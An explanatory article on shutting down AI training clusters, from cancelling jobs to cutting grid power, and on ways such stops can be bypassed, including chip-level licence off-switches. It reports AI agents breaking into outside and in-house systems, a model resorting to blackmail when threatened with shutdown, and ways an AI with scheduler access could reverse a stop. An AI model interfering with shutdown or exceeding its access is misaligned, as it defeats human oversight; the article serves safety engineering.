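# Emergency shutdown of AI training hardware and how it can be overridden

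## What it means to switch off an AI training cluster

An AI training cluster is a group of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Operators can shut a cluster down in many ways, from cancelling one job to cutting the power to a building, and people with the right access can override most of these controls, which are popularly called "kill switches". In September 2026, USA Today described "kill switch" as a catch-all phrase for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The phrase is too loose for most purposes, because it covers controls that stop a job but may leave the model intact, as well as controls that stop a model but may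 leave the chips running.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Two days later, Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, so its sponsors had begun work on it before OpenAI's disclosure.

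### What runs on a cluster

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each accelerator processes a share of the data, and after every batch the accelerators exchange results so that they all update to the same weights. A large run uses more than 10,000 accelerators for weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that carries messages between accelerators, and several laboratories are now building single clusters of more than 100,000.

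*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with clusters that spread over several neighbouring buildings, and estimates one failure every 18 minutes. In the usual method, synchronous training, every GPU must be working at once, so one failure halts the run and all the machines restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training. The restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44% of the time. Meta's newer design splits the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs each. When a part fails, only its own replica goes offline and the others keep training, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

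A workload is any job running on the cluster. Besides training, laboratories run evaluations, which test what a model can do, and finished models that answer requests. Some of those requests come from the laboratory's own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the effort of the company's agents at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, as of mid-August. These agents mostly write code, but their use for technical help and for monitoring runs has grown noticeably since January. An engineer who stops a model may therefore also stop a tool that colleagues use to keep the cluster running.

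### Stopping a workload, a model or a building

Stopping a workload is the most limited kind of shutdown. The operator cancels the job and its accelerators fall idle, but the weights and checkpoints stay in storage and the run can resume from them. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI took the broader step of shutting down the container service used for training (containers are isolated software environments in which jobs run). It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some workloads resumed under stronger controls, while others stayed paused.

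A model can have many copies in many workloads, so stopping it means ending all of them and then blocking access to its weights. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. These steps do not idle the hardware. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities, and confined it to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allotted to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, as researchers found other uses for the chips.

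Losing access to a model does not always stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent is a model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that calls the model and uses its answers. A harness that loses its connection to one company's model can call another company's. The harness is small and can run on almost any computer.

Cutting off a whole building sounds the most drastic but may be the easiest to do. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told the same newspaper that shutting down one data centre "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug. But doing so could also stop other work, because a single site may hold many workloads or serve several users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site can supply about 1,037 megawatts to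 its computers, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The company that can cut the power may also not be the one running the model. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, for example, as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceXAI.

The effect of switching off one building on a training run depends on the software. Under synchronous training, the whole run halts, including the parts in other buildings. Meta's newer design keeps each replica inside one building and spreads the replicas across several. This design can keep a run going when a server breaks, so the run could also continue in the other buildings at reduced speed.

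The Indian Express (2026) is more pessimistic than Vermeer, reporting that AI systems cannot be shut off at a single point because they run in data centres across the world and have backups against outages. The two sources describe different targets. A model in public use may well run at many sites at once. A training run is much easier to halt because its chips need a fast network between them, which confines it to a handful of neighbouring buildings, although copies of its checkpoints may be stored anywhere.

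### Emergency stops, interlocks and other controls

Engineers who work on factories and chemical plants already have names for most of these controls.

An **emergency stop** is a control that a person uses to halt equipment immediately, like the red button at the foot of an escalator. The European Union's machinery rules require it to work at all times and in every operating mode. The stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. Training clusters, by contrast, run software designed to try to recover from failures, sometimes by swapping in standby GPUs. If an operator switches off only a few servers, the software may replace them and continue the run. An emergency stop for a cluster therefore also has to disable automatic recovery.

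An **interlock** prevents or halts an action without human intervention when a set condition is not met. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Microwave Ovens*, the American standard requires every oven to have two independent interlocks, plus a monitor that stops the oven if either fails.

A **trip** is an automatic shutdown by a safety system. For example, a household circuit breaker trips and cuts the power when too much current flows. A **spurious trip** is one that happens when nothing is wrong.

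**Fail-safe** equipment goes to its safe state when it loses power, signal or response. In a lift, electric current holds the brake open, and a spring clamps it shut when the current fails. The designer must know beforehand which state is safe. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) gives the example of a valve that closes on a fault, which is the wrong choice for a plant where safety requires the valve to open. The safe state for a training run is usually easy to identify, because idle chips do no harm and little outside the laboratory depends on the run. Identifying it can be hard for a deployed model. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than a hundred participants in a conference on AI safety, notes that shutting down a system that is driving a vehicle means first handing the driving to something else.

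A **dead man's switch** stops the equipment unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The handle of a motor mower is one example. US Consumer Product Safety Commission rules require a brake to stop the blade within three seconds after the user lets go. If nobody does anything, a dead man's switch stops the equipment, while an emergency stop, like the one on an escalator, leaves it running.

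### Bypass, defeat and interference

An override bypasses a stop or an interlock, with or without permission. People do this for good and bad reasons, and an AI system can now do it itself.

A **bypass** is an override that somebody with authority has permitted and recorded under a written procedure. Machines need bypasses because technicians sometimes have to watch the moving parts with the guard off. European Union rules let a machine run with a protective device disabled only if the mode switch does four things at once: disables all other operating modes, allows dangerous movements only while the operator keeps holding a control, restricts those movements to conditions of reduced risk, and prevents anyone from triggering them through the machine's sensors. If the manufacturer cannot meet all four conditions, other protective measures must make the work area safe. Engineers call such temporary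 protections compensating measures. The emergency stop stays active in every mode.

A **defeat** is an override without permission, typically by someone who wants to keep working. The same rules require that guards "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational", where "by-pass" means a defeat. Usage is loose in AI as well. Song and colleagues use "override" for a safeguard that replaces a harmful output with a safe one, which is almost the reverse of setting a safeguard aside. A defeat may involve the same physical change as a bypass, but without a second person who knows about it, a record, or a date by which the protection must be restored.

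**Interference** is an override by the AI system that the stop is meant to halt. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction first among the incidents that companies would have to report. Song and colleagues treat systems that act to prevent their own shutdown as a separate problem from building a reliable switch, and a harder one. Some evidence supports this concern. The Indian Express recounts 2025 research by Anthropic in which its best model at the time turned to blackmail and deception when its continued operation was threatened, though the model was putting pressure on people and had not been given a switch to disable. The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 is more relevant because engineers cancel jobs through the same sort of infrastructure, but OpenAI does not report that the agents tried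 to prevent a shutdown.

A written procedure governs bypasses, and discipline or better design can discourage defeats. These measures do little to prevent interference by the AI system, so the stop has to be somewhere the system cannot reach.

### The two ways a stop can fail

An emergency stop can fail to work when needed or activate when it shouldn't. The first failure may be mechanical, as in reports to the FDA of microwave ovens that appear to keep running with the door open. People may also choose not to use the stop. Vermeer argued to USA Today that a company that shuts off a data centre risks liability and angry customers, and that if it faces no damages for not using the switch, it would not necessarily ever be rational to use it.

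The second failure, the spurious trip, wastes time and money. On Meta's figures, even a 10-minute restart of 100,000 GPUs uses up nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. But a cluster that fails every 18 minutes already restarts about 80 times a day, so one more brief stop is hardly noticeable. The expensive stops are those that last until somebody works out whether the danger was real.

Making a safety system less likely to fail when it is needed tends to make it more likely to act without cause. Engineers call the second failure *spurious activation*. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes it as a side effect of fail-safe design, because equipment that shuts down whenever it loses a signal will sometimes do so because of a loose wire.

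Overrides reduce the time lost to false alarms but can let real dangers continue. In a hypothetical year, a monitoring system trips 110 times, 100 times falsely and 10 times because of a real danger, and each trip pauses work for 10 hours. If nobody can override the system, false alarms stop work for 1,000 hours and no danger gets through. If the engineer on duty can override it alone and judges nine in ten trips of each kind correctly, false alarms stop work for only 100 hours, but one real danger continues. If overriding is easier still, and the engineer overrides 99 of the false alarms and 3 of the real ones, false alarms stop work for only 10 hours, but three real dangers continue.

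In general, if *f* is the number of false trips and *r* the number of real ones, *c* the cost of a false trip that stands, *H* the harm of a real danger that continues, and *a* and *b* the shares of false and real trips that people override, then the expected loss is

*f*(1 − *a*)*c* + *rbH*.

Making the override easier raises *a*, which reduces the first term, but it usually also raises *b*, which increases the second. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on *H*. A laboratory can calculate *c* from its electricity and hardware bills, but nobody has a good estimate of *H* for a model that might break into other companies' systems.

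Making *c* smaller would ease the conflict without changing the override. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *§ 1205.8 Findings* (2013), which accompany the mower rule, give a deliberate example. A mower that stops its blade by stopping the engine must have a powered restart, because the Commission expected that people who had to restart the engine by hand each time would disable the blade control. It considered allowing manual restart and rejected it. With the powered restart and a second control to prevent accidental starts, it expected the three-second stop to prevent 46,500 of about 77,000 injuries a year. Quick recovery from a checkpoint could similarly give engineers of a training cluster less reason to resist a stop or disable it, but it would also make the run easier to restart before anyone has found out what went wrong.

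## Stopping a running cluster: jobs, servers, network and power

Most of the controls that can stop a training cluster exist for everyday reasons, such as freeing accelerators for another job, repairing a server or letting firefighters into a room safely. They act from outside the accelerators, unlike operating licences, which would work inside the chip. The table lists them from mildest to most drastic.

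| Control | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | What can restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a job | The job's owner or a cluster administrator | Seconds to minutes | All the hardware and every other job | Anyone who may submit jobs |
| Revoking credentials | Whoever manages the accounts | Seconds, for new requests | Processes already under way | New credentials |
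| Cutting network links | Network engineers | At once, if no other path remains | The chips, working separately | Reconnection or automatic rerouting |
| Powering off servers | Holders of management accounts | Seconds if forced, longer if orderly | Management controllers, storage, cooling | A remote command |
| Cutting power to a rack | Administrators, or staff at the rack | At once | Other racks | Returning power, then a set-up procedure |
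| Emergency power-off | Anyone who can reach the button | At once | Other rooms and buildings | Staff who restore the power |
| Disconnection from the grid | The grid operator or utility | At once, outside the building | Possibly everything, on backup power | Often nothing has stopped |

### Cancelling a job

The normal way to end a training run is to cancel its job in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers. Slurm, a common scheduler, first signals the job's processes to finish. It then waits for a period that the administrators have set and kills whatever is still running, according to the manual page that Debian distributes. During the wait, the job can clean up, and a training program can save a checkpoint if it is programmed to. A job may consist of several steps, and cancelling a single step neither ends the job nor frees its servers, so in an emergency the operator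 has to be sure to cancel the whole job.

Killing a process can also fail. In *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?*, Slurm user wkudo (2025) described servers that dropped out of service because a job had not ended when Slurm signalled it to. wkudo had read that a longer timeout of about 120 seconds would give the job time to finish reading and writing. Surviving processes are more of a worry if they belong to an agent that works from a single server than if they belong to a synchronous training run, where a few processes can do little on their own.

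Anyone who has permission to submit jobs can restart a cancelled run. Laboratories can also build narrower tools, as OpenAI has done for halting evaluations.

### Credentials and network links

According to a Bloomberg report relayed by NDTV Profit, an AI kill switch could include several layers: blocking user access, revoking network and internet privileges, stopping communication between servers, and freezing computing resources.

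Revoking credentials works better on agents than on training runs. An agent keeps calling other services, and each call may require credentials, so it soon gets stuck. A training process that has already loaded its code and data can keep running until it next needs credentials, for example to fetch more data or write a checkpoint. Revocation also requires finding all the credentials, which is harder if an agent has had the chance to collect or create others.

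The effect of cutting a network depends on which network it is. In its *DGX GB200 User Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) describes a rack of 72 GPUs, of the generation on which OpenAI trains its frontier models, with separate networks for different purposes:

- The external network leads to the company's other systems and, if the operator allows it, to the internet. Cutting it isolates an agent from the outside world but does not interrupt training.
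- The storage network carries training data and checkpoints. Cutting it starves the run, though perhaps not immediately, because each server can keep a copy of recent data and temporary checkpoints on its own drives.
- The compute network connects the racks. Without it they cannot exchange results, and a synchronous run halts at the next exchange. The 72 GPUs within each rack still have their own links, which may be enough to run a finished model.
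- The management network lets administrators control the hardware remotely. Cutting it stops no work at all, and it deprives the operators of their ability to switch servers off from a distance.

Pulling out a single cable could once crash a training job. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a newer protocol, MRC, that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a failure in microseconds, while conventional networks could take seconds or tens of seconds. A network interface can now connect to eight different switches instead of one, and losing one connection cuts its maximum speed by an eighth. OpenAI saw several links drop out every minute during training with no measurable effect. It also rebooted four switches while training a recent frontier model without having to coordinate with the teams whose jobs were running.

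This makes it harder to stop a run through the network. Cutting off a few links or switches would only slow the training a little. To halt it, engineers would have to close every path between the racks, and OpenAI's training networks have millions of links. They would presumably do this by sending a command to all the switches at once.

### Powering off servers and racks

Each server in such a rack contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server on or off even when the operating system has crashed. The controller has its own connection to the management network, so it still responds when the training network is down.

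NVIDIA gives administrators two ways to shut down a server through this controller. A graceful shutdown lets the operating system close its programs first. A forced power-off cuts the power immediately, and the job loses any unsaved work. A company can limit who can change anything by giving accounts on the controller administrator, operator or read-only roles. With four GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 of these controllers, so operators would in practice send the command through the cluster's management software. If that software failed or an intruder controlled it, they would need another way to reach all 25,000.

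A server in this state still draws standby power as long as the equipment has a live supply, and anyone with the right account can use the controller to turn it back on. A server may also fail to switch off, and Lenovo's troubleshooting guide for one of its GB200 servers includes a procedure for a node that "does not power off".

The controller also has a setting that determines whether the server stays off, returns to its previous state or always starts when power returns after a cut. Staying off fits best with the European rule against restarts that nobody has ordered. With either of the other settings, an electrician who closes a breaker could start thousands of servers before anyone has decided to resume the work.

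Administrators can cut power to the whole NVIDIA rack by switching off its eight power shelves in parallel. These units convert the supply to low-voltage direct current. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts and each shelf can deliver up to 33, so four are enough to run it, and switching off one has no effect on the work. NVIDIA also makes the customer responsible for installing a main disconnect for the rack, within easy reach and labeled as controlling the entire unit.

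Restarting a rack after a power cut involves 12 to 14 minutes of waiting under NVIDIA's procedure: three to five for the capacitors to discharge, two for the management controllers to start, two for the switches inside the rack and five for the servers. Somebody must then set up the rack's internal network again by hand before running a job across several servers, unless the company uses NVIDIA's management software for the sequence. A rack-level power cut is therefore harder to reverse by accident than a command to a server.

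### Interlocks that protect the equipment

Clusters already stop automatically when something threatens the hardware. Racks this powerful need liquid cooling, and a leak can ruin the electronics. NVIDIA's guide to connecting the management software with a building's control system describes leak sensors inside each server, along each rack, and on the pipes and pumps that serve the building. A leak inside a compute server starts a shutdown timer on that server. If the management software detects a leak at rack level, it immediately cuts the output of the power shelves, and the building's system opens the circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves. If a leak affects a row of racks, the building's system cuts power to the entire row.

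The default rules in NVIDIA's *Mission Control Manual* (2025) shut down more hardware as more devices leak. If one or two devices leak, only those devices lose power. Three leaking devices in a rack shut down the rack, five in a row shut down the row, seven in a room shut down the room, and eleven in a building shut down the building. No human has to approve these shutdowns. Operators are evidently willing to let software switch off a whole data centre to protect it from water, but none of these rules respond to the model's behaviour.

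For a faulty sensor, including one that raises a false alarm by misreading, NVIDIA instead recommends an on-site inspection and no automatic power cut. This is not strictly fail-safe, because a rack with a broken leak sensor keeps running without full protection, but it avoids spurious power cuts, which could be frequent. Four sample events in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection*, all with the severity "large", cleared in 37 to 108 seconds. The log does not show whether they were brief leaks or sensor errors.

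Administrators can override a leak rule by removing it, disabling it, raising the number of leaks that triggers it, or adding a grace period before it acts. New rules have no grace period by default. In NVIDIA's example, removing the rule that protects a row takes one short command. NVIDIA expects a "sensible" administrator to keep the rules consistent with one another, but its instructions do not require a second person's approval, a compensating measure or a date for restoring the rule. A company can impose those requirements itself. If it doesn't, an override counts as a bypass rather than a defeat only because the administrator has the authority to make it.

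Accelerators also protect themselves against heat by slowing down when they get too hot and shutting off if their temperature keeps rising. Fire protection is much older than either of these interlocks. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) traces NFPA 75, the American fire standard for computer equipment, to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon data centre, which began when somebody stored magnetic tape too close to a light bulb. The standard covers alarms and both water and gas extinguishing systems.

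### The emergency power-off

The emergency power-off, or EPO, is a button that cuts the electricity to an entire computer room, and it is the control closest to the popular idea of a kill switch. In the United States, its rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code for electrical wiring. According to electrical trainer Mike Holt's *Understanding Requirements for IT Equipment* (EC&M, 2018), the switch must be readily accessible from the main exit and must disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it, along with the room's dedicated ventilation and air conditioning. With some exceptions, it must also disconnect the batteries.

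The emergency power off (EPO) switch exists because of the backup batteries. Firefighters normally shut off a building's main supply before using water. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) points out that this isn't enough in a computer room, because the backup power system keeps the equipment live and the crew could electrocute themselves. The EPO switch disconnects the backup power too, so it stops equipment that an ordinary power cut would leave running. However, it was designed for fires, and it gives a running job no warning.

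Almost anyone in the room can use an emergency power off (EPO) button. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a covered button at each exit door of the server room. People who notice a danger must first contact nearby staff, but if nobody is available, they should press the button themselves. An AI laboratory that wanted to use an EPO to stop a model would have to accept that visitors and cleaners could also press the button, or restrict access to the room more tightly.

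Accidental use is a long-standing problem. IEEE and TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button* both report that people mistake the EPO for the button that opens the door, and TechTarget describes accidental activation as historically a major cause of data centre outages. Matthew Huff's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* describes a power failure at the subway's control centre that disrupted trains in August 2021. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was someone pressing the EPO, which had no protective cover and still had none when they inspected it. Huff also describes an incident at an insurance company about 25 years earlier, when an operator stood between visiting schoolchildren and the mainframe to protect it, leaned back, and hit the button.

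Deliberate misuse happens as well. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that a disgruntled technician pressed the EPO button at the data centre that controls California's electrical grid late on Sunday, 15 April 2007. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours. These cases show that an exposed button is a hazard, but they are anecdotes, and none of the sources gives a rate of accidental activation per data centre or per year.

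Since 2011 the electrical code has permitted "additional means to prevent unintentional operations" of the button, according to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*. These can include staff training and limits on access, and installers had already used breakaway locks for many years. The 2011 edition also allowed the button to be outside the computer room, according to IEEE. EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment* reports that designers have more freedom over the controls where the operations count as critical. These provisions make the button harder to press by mistake, but they do not give the operator permission to disconnect it.

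Many designers avoid the problem by not installing an EPO switch. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* explains that IT managers dread the switch as a single point of failure, and that it is not mandatory for data centres. Article 645 lets builders use simpler wiring methods, for example under raised floors, if they meet a list of conditions that includes the switch. Those who follow the standard wiring rules can ignore the article. *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, by a building official who writes as jar546, says that the 2026 edition of the code moves the conditions to a different section but keeps the choice. jar546 admits to having enforced the switch for years without realising that it was optional, and says the designers who argued about it did not know either.

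Some data centres probably have no emergency power-off button, though other rules may still require one. The section *Disconnecting Means* in the California Code of Regulations calls for a similar switch in computer rooms, subject to an exception. An older federal security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, requires organisations to be able to cut the power to a malfunctioning component without sending anyone close to it. It requires them to protect the shutoff from accidental or unauthorised use only for high-impact systems.

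### Disconnection from the grid

Grid operators can cut a data centre's power from outside. Under Senate Bill 6, which Texas adopted in June 2025, data centres and other large, non-critical users of electricity must accept cuts when the grid has to shed load to avoid a wider failure, as Utility Dive reported. The law applies to those that connect to the transmission system after 31 December 2025, and the utility must confer with the customer where feasible, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. This power is also called a "kill switch", for example in Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. It is meant to protect the grid and might not stop any computing.

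Backup power can keep the equipment running when the grid supply fails. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, switches the equipment to batteries almost instantly when the grid voltage drops. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start, and the generator can then run for as long as it has fuel. Some sites cover the gap with a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. In a separate, voluntary programme, the Texas law explicitly allows users of 75 megawatts or more to switch to their own generators instead of reducing their power use.

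On 22 July 2026, many data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time without anyone ordering it. A mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service at 7:56 am, and the data centres' protection systems responded to the disturbance by switching to backup power. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in its history. The computers were largely unaffected. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, wrote in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in such a transfer "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

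In a smaller event two years earlier, in July 2024, a failing line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of this loss to a control that counts disturbances. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the control moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. The control needs a manual reset, as an emergency stop should, but it disconnects only the grid supply, so the computers keep running.

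The amount of backup power varies from site to site. A training run that can resume from a checkpoint needs generators less than a bank's payment system does, so a company might reasonably buy less backup for it. Anyone who plans to stop a cluster by cutting its supply needs to know which equipment the batteries and generators feed.

### What a sudden stop does to the grid

Generators must match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disconnects, they briefly produce too much power and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. In July 2026, the first 2,970 megawatts to disconnect raised the voltage so much that a second group of data centres disconnected. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. In 2024, the frequency reached 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal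 60, and took about four minutes to settle.

A real emergency stop would have the same effect on the grid, and so would cancelling the jobs while leaving the hardware on. The rack in NVIDIA's manual draws about 120 kilowatts at work and 28.5 in a sample reading with all its GPUs idle, so cancelling its job would cut its demand by roughly three-quarters. If the same proportion held at the largest site on Epoch AI's list, ending all the jobs together would cut demand by about 790 of the site's 1,037 megawatts within seconds. That is about half the loss in 2024, which the eastern grid absorbed without serious trouble. Synchronous training already causes such swings whenever a fault halts a run.

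The risk of a blackout is thus a weak reason for refusing to stop one cluster, though it would be a better reason for not stopping every large cluster in a region at once. Operators could reduce the risk by cancelling jobs in groups over a few minutes, if the model were not too dangerous to leave running that long.

Regulators are working to reduce accidental disconnections. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, to file initial standards for large computing loads by 31 December. PJM expects that requirements to stay connected through brief faults will follow in 2027. Texas has had such requirements since 1 August 2026, and according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*, they also govern how sites return to normal operation. These rules should not prevent a deliberate stop, but they could slow the recovery, because a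 gigawatt of demand returning all at once can disrupt the grid as much as a sudden disconnection of the same size.

### Automatic restart

Backup power keeps the hardware running when the main supply is cut. If servers do go down, management software automatically restarts their work. NVIDIA's software, for example, saves frequent checkpoints, identifies the faulty component and restarts the work on healthy servers.

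Schedulers may do something similar on their own. Slurm marks a server as down if it doesn't respond within a set time, and may then requeue the server's jobs, depending on another setting. In *Why is my job killed when ResumeTimeout is reached*, a Slurm user, Xaver, expected the scheduler to requeue a job but found that the job had been killed. The discussion *Jobs canceling when nodes become unreachable* began with the same complaint, from administrators who wanted their jobs to survive a brief loss of contact. An operator who cuts the power to some servers therefore cannot be sure whether the job will end or restart elsewhere.

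Operators should cancel the job and block new submissions before powering off the servers, so that the scheduler has nothing to requeue. They also have to suspend the recovery software and set the servers to stay off when power returns. A plan that relies on cutting electricity has to include disconnecting the batteries and generators. If an AI system has access to the scheduler or the management network, it could reverse several of these steps, so operators would need a control that depends on neither.

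### What a stop costs

Most of the direct cost of a brief stop comes from lost work and idle chips. Suppose that a run uses *N* accelerators at a price of *p* dollars an hour each, saves a checkpoint every *I* hours and takes *R* hours to restart. A power cut can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. The expected loss is

*Np*(*I*/2 + *R*).

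For example, a cluster might have 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a restart time of 30 minutes. A cut then loses an average of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 hours, which costs 0.75 × 100,000 × $3 = $225,000. The loss ranges from $150,000 if the cut comes just after a checkpoint to $300,000 if it comes just before the next one.

An orderly stop saves the model first. If saving takes *S* hours, the loss is *Np*(*S* + *R*). With a save time of three minutes, that is 0.55 × 100,000 × 3 = $165,000, or $60,000 less than the power cut. Saving first is worthwhile only if it takes less time than half the checkpoint interval. With a checkpoint every six minutes, the power cut would also cost $165,000 on average, so the orderly stop would gain nothing. Large clusters have good reason to save that often. Meta estimates one failure every 18 minutes, and at that rate a synchronous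 run with 30-minute intervals would usually crash before its next checkpoint.

The restart time can matter much more. TechTarget warns that an accidental EPO may lead to extended downtime because the computers have not shut down properly. If a power cut lengthened the restart from 30 minutes to two hours, the average cost of the stop in the example would rise to 2.25 × 100,000 × 3 = $675,000. This is a good reason to cancel the job and leave the servers on whenever that is enough.

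Both formulas leave out the time the laboratory spends investigating. Each hour of waiting costs another $300,000 if the chips have no other work, so a ten-hour investigation adds $3 million, 50 times the $60,000 saving. For a long stop, the laboratory therefore has little financial reason to delay even three minutes for a checkpoint, though it may still want one as evidence of what the model had become. If the danger is what an agent is doing to outside systems, the operators can cut the external network at once and save the checkpoint afterwards, because the storage network is separate.

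## Off-switches built into the chips

Only people who are in the building or hold the right accounts can use a data centre's power and network controls. These controls do not work against smugglers who have moved chips to another country, or against a company that ignores an order to stop. Some researchers have therefore proposed putting the off-switch inside the accelerator. The chip would need a digitally signed operating licence, and would stop computing if the licence expired without being renewed.

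### Petrie's security blocks

James Petrie published a detailed design in September 2025. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", through every accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or steering data in one direction or another. The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same steps:

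1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does nothing.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for a single use. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key that nobody else has. The signed reply is the licence.
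4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block lets through lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls. A chip with broken parts gives faulty results, so the whole chip becomes useless.

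Making a chip depend on licences is a dead man's switch, since the chip stops when no licence arrives. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. It is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵. The block also holds no secrets to steal, because it checks signatures with a public key, which can't create them.

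To unlock a chip that uses Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In computer security, an attacker usually needs to find only one gap. If an attacker had to disable all 10,000 blocks on a chip and succeeded with each one 99.9% of the time, only about one chip in 22,000 would end up unlocked and working. This assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a flaw in a shared design could affect all of them at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

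### What the blocks would cost

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allots to each block are enough. Makers of payment cards and terminals have found that protection against physical attacks takes extra space, power and design effort, and Petrie's allotment leaves little room for it. But even blocks five times as large would occupy only 2.5% of the chip, and a designer could use fewer of them, so the objection is a better reason to distrust the 0.5% figure than to reject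 the idea.

Other drawbacks are harder to estimate. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. Renewals also need a channel out of the data centre. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes, presumably assuming fewer blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes at each renewal and need a billion signed replies. Companies that keep a data centre off the internet for security might object to regularly sending any data out, because somebody could hide stolen data in it.

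### Why it is not an emergency stop

Petrie's main goal is to prevent people from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. The analysis focuses on a secret project, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, that wants to unlock chips in bulk. Whether a stolen chip stops today or next week doesn't matter much for that goal, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. If a training run became dangerous, refusing to renew its licences could leave it running for days.

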